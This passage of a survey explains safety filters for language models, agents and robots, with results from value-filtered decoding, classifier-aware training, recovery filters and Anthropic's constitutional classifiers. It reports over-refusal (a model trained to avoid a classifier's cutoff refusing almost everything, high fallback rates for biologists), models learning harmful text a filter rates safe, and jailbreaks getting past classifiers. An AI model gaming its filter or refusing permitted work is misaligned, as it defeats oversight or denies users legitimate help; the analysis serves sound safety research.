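With an exact value function, any threshold above zero would make every response safe. After the last token, the value is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so the filter would never permit an unsafe ending. It also would not get stuck after a permitted first token, because the current value is the average of the values after each possible next token, so at least one next token has a value no lower than the current one. But an exact value function would have to judge finished responses perfectly. By the theorem of Ball, Gluch and colleagues, no efficient program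 can do this for some kinds of harm.

The threshold also limits how many safe responses the filter disturbs. Suppose the model would answer a prompt safely 900 times out of 1,000, and *c* is 0.2. Consider the runs in which the value ever falls below 0.2. At that moment, less than a fifth of such runs would go on to end safely, so there is at most one safe run for every four unsafe ones. Only 100 runs are unsafe, so the filter disturbs at most 25 of the 900 safe runs, or 2.8%. In general, if *p* is the probability of a safe response, then

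share of safe responses disturbed ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*,

averaged over the prompts of the safe responses. The bound is weaker for riskier prompts. If only half the responses to a prompt would be safe, it allows the filter to disturb 25% of them.

Nobody has the exact value function, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small neural network to estimate it from the model's internal activations. They train it on responses to 5,000 prompts. Another language model labelled the responses as safe or unsafe, and the researchers agreed with 91% of the labels in a check of 280 examples.

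The bound may not hold when the filter uses estimated values, but a calibration step provides a replacement. The designer collects safe responses from the unfiltered model and records the lowest estimated value in each. The designer then sets the threshold as high as possible while keeping the share of these responses that the filter would disturb slightly below a chosen level α. The filter will then disturb a new safe response of the same kind with probability at most α.

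Unlike a proof of robustness, this guarantee limits disturbance on familiar data and does not ensure safety if the estimates are wrong. It holds even if the estimates are random numbers, although such a filter would do nothing for safety. It requires new prompts and responses to come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three modestly sized models. The filter draws up to 40 candidates for each token and takes the first one that meets the threshold. If none does, it uses the candidate with the highest estimate, so it never abstains. The table gives results for HH-RLHF, a prompt collection with many harmful requests. Without the filter, 84% of responses were harmless.

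| α | Responses unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

Letting the filter disturb at most 5% of safe responses brought no measurable gain in safety. To raise the share of harmless responses by about ten points, the designer had to allow it to disturb up to 45% of safe responses. Part of the drop in helpfulness is intended, because the judge counted help with a crime as helpful. Other methods that steer the model token by token changed every response. Value filtering matched or beat them on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness on two of the three datasets. It had no such advantage on the third, but its responses stayed closer to the original ones.

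This kind of filter can also make a response worse. When a user asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the unfiltered model suggested safe alternatives, while the filtered model began to describe a Molotov cocktail.

Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a threshold is less sensitive to errors in the estimates than a common alternative, which multiplies each token's probability by *e*<sup>λ*V*</sup>. If estimates can be off by η, that method's next-token distribution can shift by up to tanh(λη/2) in total variation distance, which is 46 percentage points when λ = 10 and η = 0.1. With a threshold, an error changes the distribution only if it moves a token across the threshold. Suppose the tokens within η above the threshold have 2% of the permitted tokens' total probability, and those within η below it have the same probability as that group. The shift is then at most 2 points. If each group's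 probability is instead half the permitted total, the shift can reach 50 points. The advantage therefore depends on few tokens having values near the threshold.

In an experiment that added random noise to the estimates, value filtering gave more harmless responses than the alternative in 14 of 15 comparisons, including three without added noise. Many of the differences were only a few points, and each figure had a standard error of about two points. Random noise is also a milder test than an attacker who searches for harmful text that the estimator rates as safe.

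### Training the generator to avoid borderline outputs

If the filter is a classifier that blocks responses above a certain risk score, a developer can train the model to avoid being blocked. Ball and Haupt (2026) warn in *Don't Walk the Line* that this can push the model towards responses just below the cutoff, where the classifier makes the most mistakes.

Their argument starts with the classifier's score *t*, which is higher for riskier responses. Releasing a response becomes less valuable as *t* rises, and blocking it becomes more valuable or stays equally so. At the best cutoff, the two options are worth the same. The system takes the better option on either side, so its utility is lowest at the cutoff. Ball and Haupt therefore train the model with the reward

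*R* = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|,

where *u* is a helpfulness score from another model and 0.5 is the cutoff. A response with a score of 0.49 earns only 0.01 from the second term, while one with a score of 0.02 earns 0.48.

A clearly harmful response with a score of 0.98 also earns 0.48, because the filter will easily catch it. The theorem permits this but doesn't show that it helps the user. If every refusal is worth the same to the user, raising the score from 0.6 to 0.98 doesn't help them.

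Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. Responses were at most 96 tokens long. A judge model scored the output of the whole system, including the filter, before and after training. Helpfulness scores run from 1 to 4, and a lower harmfulness score is better.

| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
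|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in all four models with little change in helpfulness, although each result comes from a single training run. When the researchers removed *u* from the reward, the three larger models still did well, but the smallest began to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal is clearly safe, so it earns nearly the full reward for avoiding the cutoff.

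The quality of the classifier matters too. With the smaller ShieldGemma 2B as the filter, training without *u* cut the helpfulness of Qwen2.5 7B from 2.99 to 2.10. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the model may also learn to write harmful text that the classifier confidently rates as safe. They leave open what happens if the company later installs a different classifier. The optimality theorem for robots trained with a perfect filter doesn't apply here, because the classifier makes mistakes.

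### Steering to safety instead of refusing

A chatbot can usually refuse safely, but an agent that is steering a car towards an obstacle cannot. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter for such agents on the same principles as Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem. Its monitor and its fallback both come from one safety value function,

*V*(*z*) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>*t* ≥ 0</sub> ℓ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>).

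In this formula, *z* is the agent's text-based record of the situation, π is a policy, and ℓ measures how far the state *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is from failure. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value is the smallest margin the best possible policy would reach, so a negative value means failure is unavoidable.

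Unlike Einbinder and colleagues' value, which depends on how the model would continue, the value in this formula depends only on what the best fallback could achieve. It stays the same if the company switches to another agent, so one filter can guard many agents without access to their weights.

Pandya and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters to estimate this value by trial and error in a simulator. In a driving task with text descriptions of the road, the trained model reached the goal safely in 77% of runs when it did all the steering. A comparison system that received the simulator's exact state succeeded in 85%.

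They then used the model as a filter for three other language models that were driving. For comparison, they trained a monitor that predicts whether the next action will cause a crash and, if so, stops the simulation. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash, and it did not increase the share of runs that reached the goal. Adding a steering fallback helped little, because a warning one step ahead usually came too late. The filter trained on long-term outcomes intervened earlier and had the highest success rate with all three models.

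In a shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart under $50 before checkout. The model succeeded with five of eight carts before training and seven after. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, so a capable general model may already be able to recover in everyday tasks.

In a third test, the filter could only advise a simulated human driver. Its advice raised the success rate from 45% to 64%, and from 26% to 42% for a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. The researchers supplied the correct steering action in the filter's prompt, so this test measured how well the filter could phrase advice, not whether it could find a safe course.

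None of these filters is robust in the strict sense. In the first driving task, the monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which its fallback failed to recover. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action. The database company could use a copy of its database, because running a query on the copy shows whether the query alters a record. No comparable simulator exists for the effects of medical or legal advice.

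### What the methods need from the proposer

The methods differ in how much access and cooperation they need, and so in what a hostile proposer can do.

| Method | What it needs from the proposer | What a hostile proposer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, with or without correction | Next-token probabilities | Write useless but valid text, or never finish |
| Value-filtered decoding | Next-token samples and internal activations | Write harmful text that the estimator rates as safe |
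| Boundary Guidance | Cooperation in training | Write harmful text that the classifier rates as safe |
| Recovery filter | Proposed actions only | Seek out situations in which the value estimate is wrong |

A company that rents a model from another firm may lack the access that the first three methods require. For this reason, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out masking for services such as OpenAI's. The firm running the model can apply the mask itself, but the company must then trust that firm to do so.

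Masking is the only method in the table that guarantees its property against every proposer, because a parser can check a grammar exactly. Correcting the distortion that masking introduces helps only if the model's preferences are worth preserving, so it doesn't help with a hostile agent.

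## What happens in practice when the proposals are unfamiliar

Companies often put filters on models that somebody else trained and use them for tasks the filter's designers never tried. How useful the outputs remain depends on three disputed points: whether a policy needs to be trained with its filter in place, whether a filter that relies on learned predictions works outside its training data, and how good the fallback is. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give partial answers to all three.

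### Does the proposer need training with the filter?

Oh and colleagues' optimality theorem doesn't cover policies that never trained behind their filter, so only measurements can show how much such policies lose. Bolla (2026) measured this loss in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* for three vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The three policies finish most tasks in the standard simulated benchmarks but often knock things over on the way.

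The policy gives the robot ten actions at a time, which cover half a second. The robot carries out five and then queries the policy again. Because the policy's output is partly random, a filter can draw 16 different candidate sequences at each decision. Bolla's filter runs the first candidate in an exact copy of the simulator. If that candidate breaks no rule, the robot executes it. Otherwise the filter simulates the other 15 and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 break a rule, the filter also tries two fallback motions: lifting the gripper by about 2 cm, and lifting it while moving away from the nearest object.

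An episode counts as unsafe if the robot moves an object more than 5 mm when it should leave it alone, presses with more than 200 newtons, hits itself, or tilts a carried object too far. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight pairings of a policy with a benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. Task success changed by no more than three percentage points in seven of the pairings. In the other, the policy π<sub>0.5</sub> on the benchmark LIBERO-10, success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%, but the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, and the share that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

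The 30.8-point gain warrants some caution because it comes from three kitchen tasks, one of which accounts for 24 of the 33 episodes that the filter made safe. The robot completed that task in only 8.5% of unfiltered runs, so there were few successes that a filter could have prevented.

These losses are much smaller than those a late filter caused for the delivery robot and for the best baseline in Wu and colleagues' attack-and-defence game. A likely reason is that a robot arm gains nothing by knocking over a bowl. The filter changed π<sub>0.5</sub>'s choice at fewer than 5% of decisions, and the arm could still reach its goal with a small detour. Training with the filter probably matters most when the task itself rewards unsafe actions.

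### Why a model that detects danger may choose badly

A real robot has no exact simulation of its surroundings, so Bolla tested whether learned models could replace the simulator. Bolla trained six networks, called critics, to predict which candidates would break a rule. The usual score for such predictions is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect critic scores 1.

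When Bolla pooled the candidates from all situations, the five critics that were given the proposed movement scored between 0.778 and 0.864. When they ranked the 16 candidates within one situation, they scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing. The sixth critic was given only the situation, yet its pooled score was also 0.864.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot makes half its decisions beside a glass and half in open space. Beside the glass, 12 of the 16 candidates would knock it over, while in open space all 16 are safe. A critic rates every candidate beside the glass as risky and every other candidate as harmless. Now draw one unsafe and one safe candidate at random. The unsafe one always comes from beside the glass. The safe one comes from open space in 16 of 20 cases, and the critic then ranks the pair correctly. In the other four cases the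 ratings tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is

16/20 + ½ × 4/20 = 0.9.

This critic is good at detecting danger but no help in choosing what to do about it. Beside the glass, it can only choose among the candidates at random, so it picks a safe one a quarter of the time.

In Bolla's tests, when the first candidate was unsafe and at least one other was safe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. Other kinds of learned model did no better. One video model predicted where disturbed objects would end up with a median error of 6.5 mm, worse than the 5.8 mm error from assuming that nothing moves.

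The critics may have had too little suitable training data. A critic can learn to choose between safe and unsafe candidates only from decisions that include both, and only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) did. More such decisions might help, although a follow-up check found that ranking improved only slightly as their number increased.

### A bound on the loss, and what it permits

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* gives a formal limit on how much return a filter can cost an existing policy. Let *J*(π) be the expected return of the original policy and *J*(π′) its return with the filter. Let ε be the largest advantage, meaning how much better or worse a single action can be than the policy's usual behaviour. Let δ be the largest KL divergence, in any situation, between the filtered and the original choice of actions. Then

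*J*(π) − *J*(π′) ≤ √2 γ ε √δ / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is

√2 × 0.99 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400.

If each reward is at most 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore permits a loss 14 times as large as the highest possible return. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, δ would have to be about 0.0000005.

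Much of this looseness comes from the derivation. The proof first turns δ into a total variation distance of at most √(δ/2), or 0.071, and then divides by (1 − γ)². One factor of 1 − γ is enough. The loss equals the discounted sum of the filtered actions' average disadvantages along the path that the filtered system takes. Each term is at most 2ε times the total variation distance, so

*J*(π) − *J*(π′) ≤ √2 ε √δ / (1 − γ) ≈ 14.

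The filter doesn't meet the condition for this limit, which would otherwise be useful. It outputs a single planned path, which the derivation treats as a distribution whose spread shrinks to zero. The KL divergence between that distribution and the policy's continuous one grows to infinity as the spread shrinks, so no finite δ exists.

In the experiments, a simulated car had to reach any of four parking spaces without hitting an obstacle. The researchers trained a separate policy for each space, so the combined policy offered four manoeuvres at a time. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the manoeuvres that the policy initially preferred. The table shows how many runs out of 50 reached a space when the filter planned one or two seconds ahead.

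| What the filter follows | Wall, 1 s | Wall, 2 s | No wall, 1 s | No wall, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely manoeuvre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The best of four separately filtered manoeuvres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All four manoeuvres in one calculation | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

No filter allowed a collision. The first two usually failed because the car stopped safely and stayed where it was. The third could switch to a different parking space when the preferred one became unreachable. All three worked with the same policies, so a better filter can sometimes recover utility without retraining. However, the third filter does not guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next step.

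Its average return with the wall was 366 when it planned two seconds ahead, compared with 528 for the unfiltered policy without obstacles. The gap therefore includes the return lost by driving around obstacles as well as the return lost to the filter.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training with the filter. An experiment could do so by starting with three copies of one of Bolla's policies. The first would get extra training behind the filter, the second the same amount without it, and the third none. All three would then run behind the same filter on familiar tasks, altered tasks, and tasks whose quickest solution breaks a rule. If the first copy did better than the second only on the last kind of task, companies could safely add filters after training for most other work. If it did better on all three kinds, they would need access to the policy's training.

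### Does a learned filter work away from its training data?

Even an exact simulator helps less when the robot's estimates of object positions are wrong. Bolla randomly shifted the objects in the filter's simulated copy of the scene. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on the benchmark LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10.

Bolla also ran the filter with a network that reads positions from images. For objects the robot should leave alone, the network's median error was 0.56 mm, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 mm. Its errors were larger for the objects the robot handled. The filter improved safety by 6.5 percentage points less with this network than with random errors of a similar median. At a quarter of the decisions, a misread position made a rule appear already broken, so the filter stopped checking it. A low median error on familiar scenes therefore doesn't show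 that a filter will work.

Filters that learn their whole model of the world can also mistake unfamiliar dangers for safe outcomes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose filter learned from images to predict what would happen next. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of the forbidden areas. When the model had to predict such an entry, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied on those predictions would have let the car drive in.

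Seo and colleagues train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much the networks disagree. Strong disagreement suggests that the training data didn't cover the situation, so their filter treats it as a failure to avoid, just like a collision. Like Bajcsy and Fisac's filter, theirs hands control to a fallback policy while the robot can still avoid both. The measure is designed to ignore ordinary randomness, such as a block's unpredictable wobble, because more data wouldn't remove it.

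The filter needs a threshold for how much disagreement is too much. Seo and colleagues set it with held-out recordings. For each recording, they find the level of disagreement that all but a small share of its steps stay below. With 99 recordings and a permitted error of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th smallest of these levels. For a new recording of the same kind, there is then at least a 95% chance that all but that small share of its steps stay below the threshold.

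Like Einbinder and colleagues' calibration for text, this limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit missed dangers. The networks might all agree on a wrong prediction, and a hostile proposer could search for such cases.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Each method ran from 1,000 random starting positions.

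| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned model, ignoring uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Learned model, avoiding lack of knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Learned model, avoiding all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Avoiding unfamiliar situations reduced failures by ten points but raised successes by only four. Most of the difference came from runs in which the robot stayed safe but never finished. The version in the last row, which couldn't distinguish lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, had the fewest failures but succeeded less often than the robot without a filter.

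The policy in this test had also produced the recordings the filter learned from, so its proposals were not really unfamiliar. A second test came closer to using unfamiliar proposals. Seo and colleagues trained a filter for a real robot arm playing Jenga, where players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They then replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had toppled the tower. It fell less often with the new filter than with the one that ignored uncertainty. The researchers don't claim a guarantee for the whole system. They assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its view.

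The policy, like the filter's own model, can be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* estimates how unfamiliar a situation is to the policy and makes the filter more cautious when the policy is likely to be unreliable. The test used simulated race cars. At each step, the filter computes how much clearance the car would have if it made its best emergency stop. The filter lets the car lose at most 8% of that clearance per step at its most cautious setting and at most 55% at its most permissive.

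Every setting in this range keeps the car safe if the filter's assumptions about the car and the track are correct, so the filter can switch between settings freely. No setting is guaranteed to be safe if those assumptions are wrong. The researchers trained the policy on tracks with gentle left-hand corners and tested it on tracks with sharp corners in both directions. They then made the track slippery without updating the filter. They ran each method for 60 laps on each surface.

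| Filter | Normal grip: crashes | Normal grip: lap time | Slippery: crashes | Slippery: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the cautious one and about half a second to a second faster. That gain is small compared with the time filtering adds. With normal grip, laps with the adjusted filter took 28% longer than the 15 laps the unfiltered car completed.

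The confidence score came from laser scans of the track, which can't detect friction. It helped on the slippery track because the sharp corners were both unfamiliar and the places where low grip was most dangerous. On a familiar track that had become slippery, confidence might stay high, and the filter would then remain permissive. The researchers say explicitly that confidence must be low in the places where the filter's model is wrong, and they call their results preliminary.

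To find out how often that condition holds, researchers would have to vary the two kinds of unfamiliarity separately. They could drive the same cars on familiar and unfamiliar tracks, each with normal and low grip. The important case is the familiar track with low grip, which the existing test left out. If the adjusted filter crashed there as often as the permissive one, its score would reflect only how unfamiliar the track looked. Researchers could also test a policy trained to cause crashes despite the filter, using the simulator's true physics to determine the outcome. They could trust either filter outside its training data only if failures stayed rare in all these cases and the robot still finished its task.

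### How much usefulness does the fallback preserve?

Much of the safety benefit in Bolla's experiments came from simple fallbacks. On LIBERO-Spatial, when the first candidate was unsafe, in 43% of cases none of 64 candidates from the policy was safe. Removing the two lifting motions lowered the filter's safety rate by 5.8 points on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 points on LIBERO-10. A filter that used only the lifting motions and ignored the other 15 candidates came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full version's safety rate, respectively. It lowered the success rate on LIBERO-10 by 7.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the full version. A short lift works well as a fallback because the robot can usually continue afterwards, whereas the car in the parking tests often stopped permanently.

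The simplest fallback for a language model is to refuse. The filters that trigger refusals are statistical, because there is no exact test for harms such as dangerous help with chemistry. Unlike the formal filters in earlier sections, they have no proof behind them, only measurements of how often they stopped the attacks that testers tried and how often they blocked ordinary requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such filters as one of several layers of protection and acknowledges that safeguards can make models less useful.

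The best-documented example is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer while the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works for most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

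*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A detector that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activations during every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. The table compares the final system with the earlier designs the researchers tested. A "serious weakness" here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

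| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it refused one request in 2,000, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt first system.

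Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 serious weaknesses in the rebuilt first system in 695,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, the final system would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The evidence for lower cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. Cunningham and colleagues also report that paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system, but experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

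All these attackers were people, so the tests don't cover a model that is itself trying to get harmful text past the filter.

### When a weaker model answers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer some flagged requests, which was more helpful than refusing them. This happened when the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

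Anthropic reported that the fallback was active in fewer than 5% of sessions, but evaluators who used other questions found very different rates. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, recorded the fallback in about 8% of its tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from two more evaluators.

| Requests | Share that Fable 5 refused or diverted |
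|---|---|
| Average sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All four rows used the same filter, and only the requests differed. A biologist's questions hardly overlap with average traffic, so the total variation bound allows the biologist to lose almost everything even when the average user notices little.

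The weaker model recovered much of the performance lost to refusals. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 with its fallback correctly answered 93.18% of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, the system passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the weaker model may not account for the whole gap.

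Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted access to it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company responded by training a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, then measured Fable 5 at 54.8% on its software engineering benchmark, about ten points lower than in early June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so the stricter filter had removed about half of Fable 5's lead. Results for other professional services hardly changed.

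Better classifiers later reversed some of these losses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in August. Research in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity.

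Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) allows a rough check of the fallback's quality in programming. In a command-line test, weaker models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. The system scored 85.02% with their help and would have scored 79.03% if those 23 tasks had counted as failures. The difference means that it succeeded in 16 of the 23.

Users can judge a fallback only if they know when it happens. Fable 5's safeguards for requests about developing advanced AI models were at first invisible to users. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", while invisible ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. The company called hiding them a mistake and made these fallbacks visible too.

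A weaker model is a safe fallback only to the extent that it can do less harm. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. The company took this as evidence that the incident had exposed no unusual abilities, but it also means that the fallback could do the same work if its own safeguards failed. As fallback models improve, they will become more useful to both legitimate users and attackers.

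To measure this trade-off, an evaluator could collect flagged requests from ordinary users, programmers, biologists and hired attackers. The strong model and several weaker ones would each answer every request in a secure setting, with a refusal as the baseline. Experts who didn't know which model wrote each answer would separately rate how much it helped a legitimate user and an attacker. A weaker model would be a good fallback if it kept most of the benefit for legitimate users but helped attackers little more than a refusal would. If benefit and harm rose together from model to model, no fallback would be both useful and safe, and the company would need a more accurate classifier or a way to verify its users.
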